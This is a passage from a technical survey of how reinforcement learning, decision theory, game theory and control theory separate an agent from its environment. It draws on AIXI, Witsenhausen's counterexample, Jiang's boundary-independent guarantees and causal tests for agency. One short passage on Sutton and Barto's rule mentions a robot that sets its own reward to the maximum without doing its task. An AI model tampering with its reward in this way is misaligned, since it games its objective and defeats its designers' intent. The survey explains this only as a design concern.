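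The intelligence measure has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. They also prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Agents can still be compared once a modeller fixes the machine, but their ranking depends on that choice.

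Another proposed standard, Pareto optimality, does not depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a second policy seems to beat the first. They take a history after which the two choose different actions, and construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment. The constructed environment is computable even if the policies are not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

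In 2016 Leike concluded that no objective and non-trivial optimality result for AIXI remained. AIXI falls short because of its initial weights and limited exploration, and some equally Cartesian agents do better. One of them uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment in a countable class.

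This guarantee, called asymptotic optimality, has a serious drawback in environments with traps. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because all its remaining actions are equally good. An agent also has to explore the traps to be sure of meeting the standard, because one of them might contain a large reward.

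## Do decision theory, game theory and control theory separate chooser and world in the same way?

Three other fields model a chooser as separate from the world it acts on. Decision theory studies how one person should choose under uncertainty. Game theory studies several people whose results depend on one another's choices. Control theory studies how to keep a physical system, such as a furnace or an aircraft, behaving as its designers want. Each field puts the boundary between chooser and world in a different place, and each has well-known problems in which that boundary fails.

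### Acts, states and consequences

Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory has three basic concepts. A state is a complete description of whatever the person deciding is uncertain about. A consequence is anything that may happen to that person. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state.

Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with a person who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The states are "rain" and "dry". Utility is a number that measures how much the person values an outcome. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, because carrying it is a nuisance. Leaving it at home has a utility of −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Savage ranks acts by their expected utility:

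$$EU(A) = \sum_{S} P(S)\,u(A, S)$$

If the chance of rain is 30%, the expected utility is −0.7 for taking the umbrella and −3 for leaving it, so the person should take it.

The formula uses the same probability $P(S)$ for every act. This is reasonable here because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. If an act did change the probability of a state, the formula would give its consequences the wrong weights. The theory therefore needs states that do not depend on acts.

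AIXI's hypotheses meet this condition. Each of its deterministic programs can serve as a state, because the program determines which percepts would follow any sequence of actions, and its initial weight is the same whatever the agent does. A policy is then an act, because it produces one history for each program. Savage similarly treated a plan covering many later decisions as a single act, though he conceded that nobody could plan a whole life, or even a game of chess, this way.

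The theory also requires acts that nobody could perform. Savage derived probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts. To compare consequences on their own, he used constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. The constant act for "soaked by rain" soaks the person with rain even when there is no rain. A modeller can avoid the contradiction by calling the consequence "wet", but then has to assume that being wet is equally bad in all weather. AIXI doesn't need constant acts, because its rewards are already numbers and its initial weights come from program lengths.

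### Paying to protect a car

Suppose a driver parks on a rough street and a man offers to protect the car for $10. Repairing any damage would cost $400. The driver thinks the probability of damage is 0.05 after paying and 0.9 otherwise.

| Cost in dollars | Car damaged | Car undamaged |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 410 | 10 |
| Don't pay | 400 | 0 |

Not paying is $10 cheaper in both columns. By the dominance principle, an act with a better outcome in every state is the better act, so the driver should not pay. Savage's formula gives the same answer, because if the probability of damage is $p$ for both acts, paying costs 10 + 400$p$ on average and not paying costs 400$p$.

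But by the driver's own estimates, the expected cost is 10 + 0.05 × 400 = $30 with payment and 0.9 × 400 = $360 without it. Following dominance is a mistake here because paying greatly reduces the chance of damage. As Titelbaum points out, Savage's theory entails the dominance principle, so the theory is reliable only for problems in which the choice doesn't affect the chances in this way.

One solution is to keep Savage's formula and choose different states, which describe how the damage depends on the payment. The driver's estimates are consistent with these probabilities:

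| Cost in dollars | Damaged either way (0.05) | Damaged only without payment (0.85) | Undamaged either way (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 410 | 10 | 10 |
| Don't pay | 400 | 400 | 0 |

Not paying is no longer cheaper in every column, and the formula now gives the correct expected costs of $30 and $360. Savage did something similar in his omelette example. If a cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole dish, the modeller adds states for both possibilities.

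The philosopher David Lewis developed this approach using what he called dependency hypotheses. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that Lewis thought there was a fact about the chances of each outcome of an untaken act, but not always a fact about which outcome would have occurred. On this view, the driver can use a single hypothesis, under which the chance of damage is 0.05 after paying and 0.9 after not paying.

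Richard Jeffrey instead changed the formula, replacing $P(S)$ with $P(S \mid A)$, the probability of the state given the act. The original two-column table then gives the right answer, and acts no longer have to be independent of states.

However, a conditional probability does not distinguish causing an outcome from being a sign of it. Suppose a vandal watched the driver arrive and has already decided what to do, sparing only drivers who look likely to pay. If the vandal is a good judge of people, the probability of damage could still be 0.05 given that the driver pays and 0.9 given that the driver doesn't. Jeffrey's formula would again recommend paying, although the $10 now has no effect on whether the car is damaged.

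Causal decision theory recommends paying only if paying protects the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the theory replaces the ordinary conditional probability with a causal one. If the man does protect the car, the causal probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9, so the driver should pay. If the vandal has already decided, the probability of damage is the same for both acts, so the driver should keep the $10.

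*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) makes the same distinction between seeing, written $P(y \mid x)$, and doing, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. An environment in reinforcement learning gives probabilities of the second kind, because actions are its inputs.

### Players who choose independently

In a game in strategic form, each player has a fixed set of strategies, and payoffs depend on the combination the players choose. Every combination is possible, so a player can compare strategies while holding the other players' strategies fixed, much as AIXI compares actions while holding the environment fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

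The prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on this independence. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

If the players are twins who think alike, each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's. Conditional probabilities then favour cooperation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because the twins are isolated and neither choice affects the other.

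### Choices inside the state of the world

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) included the players' own choices in the state of the world, along with everything else that any player may be uncertain about. All players start with the same probabilities over states, and each then receives some information about which state is true. A player is rational if the action the state specifies for them has the highest expected payoff given their information.

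Aumann proved that if every player is rational in every state, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. This generalises Nash equilibrium by allowing the players' actions to be statistically linked. His example is the game of chicken, in which each player can yield or press on. Each player gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both press on. If only one presses on, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2.

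Suppose three states are equally likely: both players yield, only the first presses on, or only the second does. Each player learns only their own assigned action. A player assigned to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or press on, so yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and pressing on is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player assigned to press on knows that the other will yield, so pressing on is worth 7 and yielding is worth 6. Neither player has a reason to deviate, and each gets 5 on average. If the players randomised independently, the equilibrium payoff would be only 4⅔.

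Aumann argues that players can still choose freely when the state includes their actions, because the model takes the view of an outside observer who doesn't know what they will choose. He also says that players treat the information that led them to a choice as evidence, rather than the choice itself.

The calculation for the yielding player found the value of pressing on by changing that player's action while keeping the probabilities of the other player's actions at one half each. Every alternative therefore has a defined value, even though the state specifies that the player will not take it.

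Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that Aumann's model contradicts itself because it implies both that players know each other's strategies and that they choose independently. Aumann says that players generally do not know which actions the others take. But the rule that assigns actions to states is part of the model, and the players are certain of it.

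### Strategies that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered games in which each player submits a computer program as a strategy, and each program can read the other's text before choosing an action. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

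Comparing texts avoids an infinite regress. If each program ran the other to predict its move, neither might ever finish. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops and always stop. But Oesterheld (2018) notes in *Robust program equilibrium* that the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Even a renamed variable would therefore lead to defection.

Tennenholtz also proved that, for games in general, programs that punish anyone who deviates can sustain any combination of strategies, including randomised ones, that gives each player at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them.

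In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat point is 1. An agreement that each player independently cooperates with probability one half would give both players 2.25 on average and could also be an equilibrium, as could mutual defection. Being able to read each other's programs makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The players still choose independently, but each chooses a program. As Tennenholtz points out, a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The programs can read each other, but each player must submit a program without seeing the other's.

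### Plant and controller

Control engineers call the physical system a plant and the device that steers it a controller. The controller receives noisy measurements of the plant and sends back inputs, such as the amount of fuel to burn. A typical model is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t, v_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the plant's state, $u_t$ the input, $y_t$ the measurement, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ random disturbances. Inputs correspond to actions in reinforcement learning and measurements to observations.

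Control theory also has a separation principle, but it separates two tasks within the controller, estimating the plant's state and choosing an input. It applies to linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, where the plant is linear, costs are quadratic and the noise follows a bell curve. A single controller that stores all its measurements and inputs can calculate the best estimate of the state and then choose its input as if that estimate were exact.

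For example, suppose the controller has to match its input $u$ to an unknown state $x$, at a cost of $(x-u)^2$. If $\hat{x}$ is its best estimate from the measurements $y$, the expected cost is

$$E[(x-u)^2 \mid y] = \mathrm{Var}(x \mid y) + (\hat{x}-u)^2$$

The input has no effect on the first term, which is the remaining uncertainty. Setting $u = \hat{x}$ reduces the second term to zero.

Over many steps, this works because the controller remembers its own inputs and can subtract their effects from later measurements, so its choice of input doesn't change how accurate its future estimates are. In the two-door problem, by contrast, opening the right door had extra value because of what the agent learned from it.

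### A message through the plant

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed how much this result depends on memory. His counterexample has two controllers that act one after the other and share the same goal. The early controller measures the state $X_0$ exactly and adds an input $U_1$, at a cost of $k^2U_1^2$. The late controller receives only a noisy measurement of the result, $Y = X_0 + U_1 + N$, and subtracts an input $U_2$ at no cost. The square of whatever remains is also a cost, so the expected total is

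$$J = k^2E[U_1^2] + E[(X_0+U_1-U_2)^2]$$

The initial state is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the noise $N$ has standard deviation 1. Researchers usually compare solutions at $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$.

If the late controller also had access to $X_0$, the early controller would do nothing, the late controller would subtract $X_0$, and the cost would be zero. The entire cost therefore comes from the missing information. The two controllers could be separate devices, or a single device that loses its memory between the two steps.

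The problem is linear, quadratic and Gaussian, so linear rules might seem the natural choice. Suppose the early controller multiplies the state by $\alpha$, and the late controller responds as well as it can. With the benchmark values, the cost is

$$J(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{25\alpha^2}{1+25\alpha^2}$$

The lowest value is 0.96, which occurs when $\alpha$ is about 0.958 or 0.042.

Witsenhausen found a nonlinear rule with less than half the cost. The early controller moves every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. These values are far enough apart that the late controller can almost always distinguish them despite the noise, and then cancel the state. The early controller's input therefore also sends a signal to the late controller through the plant.

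*Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues, 2011) improved on this with a numerical search. The algorithm alternated between the two controllers, optimising one's rule while keeping the other's fixed. It started with a high penalty on early inputs, $k = 3$, and gradually lowered it to 0.2. In the best solution, the early controller's output rises in four slightly sloped steps on each side of zero. The costs given below for nonlinear rules come from the paper's comparison.

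| Rule | Early cost | Late cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Karlsson and colleagues' four steps | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

The linear costs are for $\alpha$ = 0.958. The four-step rule was the best known in 2011, and later searches have found slightly better rules.

Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, explain that working backwards from the last step fails here because the late controller does not have both measurements. The late controller's best rule depends on how the early controller has altered the state, and the early controller's best rule depends on how the late controller will respond. A designer can look for two rules that are each the best response to the other, but such a pair may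 be far from the best overall. The best linear rules form such a pair, yet they make the quantity being minimized more than five times as large as the four-step solution does.

Telsang and colleagues rewrite the problem so that the late measurement is pure noise, which neither controller affects. To compensate, they multiply the cost by the ratio of each measurement's real probability to its probability as pure noise. The early controller's influence on the measurement thus becomes part of the cost. This lets them derive two linked equations for the optimal rules, which they solve numerically.

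Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, identified a product of the two inputs as the part of the cost that makes nonlinear rules useful. In Witsenhausen's cost, this product is the term $-2U_1U_2$, which comes from expanding the square. In the family of problems they studied, linear rules are optimal whenever the cost contains no such product.

In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) determined exactly when linear rules are optimal in the original problem. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only when $k$ is at or above a threshold, which approaches 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma = 5$ their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98. The benchmark value of $k$, 0.2, is far below this, so linear rules are not optimal there.

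Under the optimal early rule in that region, the ratio of the new state to the old one keeps fluctuating as the old state grows, so no staircase with finitely many steps can be exactly optimal. Lu and Li's result concerns exact solutions, and simple rules may still perform almost as well.

### Which assumptions the fields share

The table compares the three fields with the seven separation assumptions of reinforcement learning and AIXI.

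| Assumption | Savage's decision theory | Game theory | Control theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface | Shared: fixed acts and consequences | Shared: fixed strategy sets | Shared: fixed types of input and measurement |
| Turn-taking | Dropped: a whole plan is one act | Dropped in strategic form: players choose without seeing each other's choices | Shared in models with discrete steps |
| Closed channel | Dropped: a consequence can be anything that happens to the person, including death | Shared: players affect each other only through their strategies | Shared: inputs and measurements are the only links |
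| Private state | Shared: states cannot depend on the person's choice | Shared in ordinary games, dropped by Tennenholtz | Shared in LQG problems, but Witsenhausen's late controller lacks the full history |
| Free computation | Shared | Shared, though Tennenholtz's programs have to stop | Shared: inputs can be costly, but calculating them is not |
| Single lasting agent | Shared: one person carries out the whole plan | Dropped: several players have different goals | Shared in LQG problems, dropped by Witsenhausen |
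| Free choice | Shared, but Jeffrey lets acts count as evidence | Shared: Aumann's model includes choices in the state but still compares alternatives | Shared: the designer can choose any rule |

All three fields assume a fixed interface, computation that uses no resources, and some form of free choice. Even the models that relax the separation have someone who compares alternatives from outside. In Tennenholtz's model, programmers choose freely among programs, and in Witsenhausen's, a designer chooses both rules.

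The counterexample also shows that defining the alternatives does not guarantee that the best one can be found. Every pair of rules has a definite expected cost, and the controllers affect each other only through the plant. Yet the problem becomes very hard when the controller that acts last lacks the information the first one had.

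## Where should the line between agent and environment be drawn?

Every model described so far takes the interface as given, but an engineer who models the can robot has to choose one. The agent could be the whole machine, the computer inside it, or only the program that decides when to search and when to recharge. Each option gives the agent different actions and percepts, and therefore a different learning problem.

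### The limit of control

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. The can-collecting robot's program can send any command to the motors, but it cannot control how far the wheels roll on a wet floor. The motors and wheels are therefore part of the environment. So is the camera, because the program cannot control which picture arrives. The same rule puts an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs outside the agent.

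The robot's own circuits may compute its rewards, but Sutton and Barto still place this computation outside the agent because it defines the task. A robot that could set its own reward could give itself the maximum without collecting any cans. Keeping the reward circuit out of the agent's control is a requirement the designer must meet more than a fact about the machine, since the model assumes this even if the real robot's gripper can reach the circuit.

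An agent may know a great deal about its environment. Someone can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it, and the cube remains part of that person's environment. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can evolve as the agent's control and understanding grow, which would mean giving up the fixed interface.

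One robot can also contain several agents. The can robot's high-level agent might decide to search, and a lower-level agent might then choose the motor voltages. The decision to search is an action for the high-level agent and part of the observed state for the lower-level one. Sutton and Barto ask readers where to draw the line for a person driving a car. The driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tires, or choices of destination. They leave open whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one. They say that in practice, choosing the states, actions and rewards for a task settles the boundary.

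The control rule is therefore not enough to determine the boundary, because a modeller has to know what the actions are before asking which things the agent controls. Applied strictly, the rule would also leave very little inside the agent. A voltage fault can wipe the can robot's memory chip or corrupt the circuit that computes its choices, so the agent has absolute control over neither. The modeller has to decide which failures are rare enough to ignore.

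### One learner, two guarantees

A program that learns to play Atari games typically shrinks each screen image before a neural network processes it. A modeller can treat the shrinking as part of the agent, which then receives full-size images, or as part of the environment, which then delivers small ones. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, pointed out that the program runs the same way under both descriptions, but the optimal value function $Q^*$ generally differs. This function gives the highest expected total reward after each action in each state. Two full-size screens may differ only in a detail that affects the reward but is lost in the shrinking. They then have different optimal values at full size, but they become the same small image and so share one value.

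Jiang's smallest example has one action and two equally likely contexts, A and B. The action earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has a set of candidate functions that predict the reward, and picks the one with the smallest average squared error. Here the set contains only one function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

If the modeller keeps the contexts apart, the true values are 1 and 0, and the candidate is wrong in both. If the modeller merges them, there is a single context in which the reward is 1 half the time, and the candidate is exactly right. The standard guarantee for the learned policy's expected reward is

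$$v^{\hat{\pi}} \geq v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

Here $v^*$ is the best achievable expected reward, and $\epsilon$ is the error from limited data, which is zero with unlimited data. The term $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared difference between $Q^*$ and the closest candidate. $C$ measures how well the data cover the possible actions, and equals 1 because there is only one action.

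| | Contexts merged | Contexts kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Best expected reward, $v^*$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Approximation error, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guaranteed expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |
| Actual expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A guarantee of −0.5 is trivial when no reward can be below 0. The learner has only one action, so it cannot lose anything. So the same theorem can give a perfect guarantee or a trivial one for the same learner.

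The boundary can also change the best achievable reward. Computer games draw their random events from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows from its internal state. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for correctly guessing a simulated coin toss. A player who sees only the screen can expect 0.5 at best, but one who also sees the generator's state can get 1 every time. Jiang uses "boundary 0" for the extreme choice, in which the state includes everything that will determine later random events.

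Where the line is drawn matters when one program learns by imitating another. Researchers have trained neural networks to copy planners that duplicate a game's entire memory and try out moves on the duplicate. Such a planner may be able to foresee events that look random to the network.

Jiang constructs a case in which the planner's demonstrations are useless. A game ends by giving a reward of 1 with probability $p$, which is at least one half and depends on the player's earlier moves. Jiang replaces this random reward with a hidden state, which is A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and a last move in which the player guesses the state and gets the reward only if the guess is right. A learner that cannot see the state should make earlier moves that raise $p$ and then guess A. A planner that can see the state gets the reward whatever $p$ is, so its earlier moves may be arbitrary, and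 the learner gains nothing by copying them.

### Guarantees that do not depend on the boundary

Jiang's solution is to restrict what a theorem may refer to. It can refer to the candidates' predictions and to averages over data that the learner's possible policies would naturally produce, but not otherwise to individual states. A candidate predicts the same number on any given data point wherever the modeller draws the boundary, so the averages do not depend on the boundary either.

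In the one-step problem, this means a good candidate $f^*$ no longer has to be right in every context. It has to meet two weaker conditions:

- Its average prediction equals the average reward under every policy that the candidates could recommend.
- Every other candidate's mean squared error on the training data is larger by exactly the mean squared difference between that candidate's predictions and those of $f^*$.

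The guarantee then becomes

$$v^{\hat{\pi}} \geq v^{\pi_{f^*}} - 2\sqrt{C\epsilon}$$

where $\pi_{f^*}$ is the policy that $f^*$ recommends. In the two-context example, the constant prediction of 0.5 meets both conditions, so the guarantee is 0.5 under either boundary.

The condition on squared errors is necessary because without it the learner can choose a candidate that is wrong on average over one that is right on average. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts, A and B. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which averages to the correct value, and a second predicts 0.6 in both. Their mean squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so the learner picks the second.

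Jiang also proves a guarantee of this kind for fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm for problems with many steps that repeatedly fits a function to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Both guarantees compare the learner with $\pi_{f^*}$ and do not refer to $v^*$, which depends on the boundary. Jiang does not want to abandon the older analyses, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

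But those stronger assumptions can be impossible to check. Realizability here means the true value function is among the candidates. Suppose a learner never sees the same context twice and receives rewards of 0 and 1 in no apparent order. The rewards could be coin tosses, which would make a constant prediction of 0.5 correct, or some detail of each context could determine them. Jiang proves that for any fixed amount of data, there are problems in which no algorithm can distinguish these cases much better than chance.

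The expected total reward of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not depend on where the boundary is drawn, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. Separating agent from environment helps us compare agents and solve for an optimum, and the first benefit therefore survives a change of boundary better than the second. For example, an engineer can test which of two complete robot programs performs better without deciding which parts of each are the agent.

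### Does agency itself depend on the boundary?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from value functions to agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They use four properties of agency, based largely on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that an observer must make a separate choice before judging whether a system has each one. Together, these choices form a reference frame.

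| Property | What the observer has to choose |
|---|---|
| Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings | Where its boundary runs |
| Source of action: its actions originate within it | Which causal variables to include |
| Normativity: it has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal |
| Adaptivity: its inputs influence its outputs | Which changes in behaviour count |

An observer might draw a thermostat's boundary around the control unit alone or include the heater. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C still fits the description of a system whose goal is to set the room to 20 °C. Even a rock could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Observing a system's behaviour does not settle whether it has a goal, because a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

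A working thermostat responds to temperature, but the rule that connects temperature to heating never changes. It is therefore adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame to later work. How to choose a frame is also an open question. One candidate they mention is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as an agent when doing so helps explain or predict what it does.

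The argument shows that judging whether a system is an agent requires prior choices, but not that all choices are equally good. A passenger's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physics has equations for converting measurements between frames, and no such equations exist yet for agency. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the field has studied many variants of the MDP but has no clear answer to what a standard model of an agent would be.

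Anna Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What is an agent?* supports the moderate claim that there are often many meaningful boundaries, which is weaker than the claim that any boundary will do. As Abel and colleagues report it, the essay uses an example that goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick and the agent can plausibly be either the person alone or the person and the stick together.

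In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) question the clean split between agent and environment. They argue that it comes from the Markov assumption, under which the present state contains everything relevant to the future. Without such a state, an agent has to organise its surroundings as well as act in them. They want to study agent and environment as a coupled unit.

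This is a reasonable objection to treating the environment as a fixed background, but history-based reinforcement learning formally separates agent and environment without the Markov assumption. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that the full history always works as a Markov state. Their objection that this keeps the agent detached from its environment is about the model's emphasis.

### Finding agents by experiment

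A causal test better shows how much freedom the observer has in drawing the line. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent when it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse can step left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Stepping right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left finds it with probability 0.3.

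If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that has learned about the change will step left. It will also step left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice usually sends the mouse in the opposite direction to its step.

The method changes how one part of the system works, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes. It then cuts causal links to find out why the rule changed. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position is only a means to the cheese. The mouse still adjusts to where the cheese is even though getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm identifies decisions and goals correctly under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every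 change.

Applied to harder cases, the definition gives these verdicts:

| System | Change in the world | Does the policy adapt? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | The pipe is wider | No | No |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | No | No |
| Thermostat with its designers | The heater cools the room | Yes, they design it differently | Yes |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | Actions have different effects | Generally no | Generally no |
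| Policy with its training process | Actions have different effects | Yes, after retraining | Yes |

Poole and Mackworth's textbook, as quoted by Willison (2025), counts thermostats as agents because they act in an environment. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) tests whether a machine's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and choices in a partially observable MDP, regardless of how the machine came about. Under this test, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing the world. The causal test is stricter because it requires a system to respond to an actual change.

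The line between agent and environment depends on which variables the observer chooses to model. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the observer leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the observer leaves out the readings instead. All three models are compatible descriptions of the same design process.

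Some descriptions of a system's agents are wrong. In a common learning system called actor–critic, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. A detailed model contains two agents, since the actor tries to get a high score from the critic and the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent that tries to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models. They reject a third, in which the critic is an agent but the actor is only a mechanism, because it implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward. The boundary can therefore be drawn in more than one place, but only within limits that experiments can reveal.

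The test's algorithm wrongly merges a human and a robot assistant into one agent when they share exactly the same goal. The test also requires a distinction between a policy and the process that changes it, which is hard to draw for a language model that adapts to new information in its input while its weights stay fixed. The model's policy has not changed if "policy" means the complete rule from histories to actions, but it has if "policy" means the strategy the model currently follows, in which case the model may qualify as an agent.

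*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues for looking at internal mechanisms as well as behaviour, since very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' method can include internal variables, as it does for the actor and the critic, but the modeller has to supply them. Deriving the boundary from the world's dynamics would require a method that also finds the variables.

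## Is a body part of the agent or part of its environment?

An animal's muscles are part of the animal, but under the control rule they are part of the agent's environment. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reconciled these views by drawing one boundary around the body and another around the agent inside it. The external environment is everything outside the body, and the internal environment is everything inside the body except the agent. The agent and the internal environment together make up the organism.

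### Reward from inside the organism

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, reward comes from a component of the environment called the critic. Chentanez and colleagues moved the critic into the internal environment, because an animal's brain produces its reward signals. A pat on the head is then a stimulus, which the internal environment turns into a reward. The size of the reward can depend on the state of the body, such as its blood sugar or temperature. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, add that it can depend on memories and accumulated knowledge. This critic differs from the one in an actor–critic system, which is part of the agent.

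The agent's outputs also become decisions, such as a decision to move in a certain way, and the body turns them into actions. Sensations from the external environment reach the internal environment, which passes states and rewards to the agent. In the can robot, the internal environment would contain the motors, the camera, the battery and the circuit that computes reward. The office and the cans would be external.

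Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in another paper called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write that these refinements "do not materially change the RL framework". The two environments together still receive the agent's choices and return states and rewards, so a modeller can treat them mathematically as one environment. Adopting the new diagram therefore preserves all five benefits of separation.

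### A toy monkey in a playroom

Researchers usually write a new reward function for each problem, such as a reward of 1 for winning at backgammon. Chentanez and colleagues wanted a motivational system that could stay the same across problems. They tested one in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. The agent controlled an eye, a hand and a marker that sets where a kicked ball will go.

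The designers chose changes in light and sound as salient events. The first time such an event happened, the agent began to learn a skill for making it happen again, along with a model that predicted the skill's results. The event also brought an intrinsic reward:

$$r^{i} = \tau\,\big[1 - P(\text{event} \mid \text{previous state})\big]$$

Here $P$ is the model's predicted probability that the skill will bring about the event, discounted for delay, and $\tau$ sets the size of the reward. If the light comes on when $P$ is 0.1, the agent receives 0.9$\tau$, but once $P$ has risen to 0.9, it receives only 0.1$\tau$. The agent therefore repeats a surprising event until it can do so reliably, then moves on to something else.

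The hardest event to produce was the monkey's cry, which requires a dark room, music and a ringing bell. The sequence takes 14 steps:

- The agent looks at the light switch, moves its hand there and turns on the light, because it can see the blocks' colours only in the light.
- It finds the blue block, moves its hand there and presses it to start the music.
- It returns its eye and then its hand to the switch, and turns off the light.
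- It looks at the bell, moves the marker there, looks at the ball, moves its hand to the ball and kicks it into the bell.

In a further test, Chentanez and colleagues gave an extrinsic reward, one tied to a specific task, only when the monkey cried out. Averaged over 100 repetitions, an agent that also received intrinsic rewards and could build up skills learned the task much more easily than one that received only the extrinsic reward.

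The better agent in that comparison had both learned skills and intrinsic rewards, so Barto and Şimşek separated their effects by adding an agent that learned skills without intrinsic reward. The skills brought a large improvement, but adding intrinsic reward brought no further improvement, and weighting it heavily slowed learning. The agent with intrinsic reward kept valuing some actions long after they had stopped being surprising. In a simpler playroom, rewarding improvements in a skill instead helped early on but later distracted the agent. Barto and Şimşek argue that a single task is a poor test of a reward meant to build skills for many future tasks. Even so, the playroom results are better evidence for reusable skills than for this form of intrinsic reward.

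### Intrinsic does not mean internal

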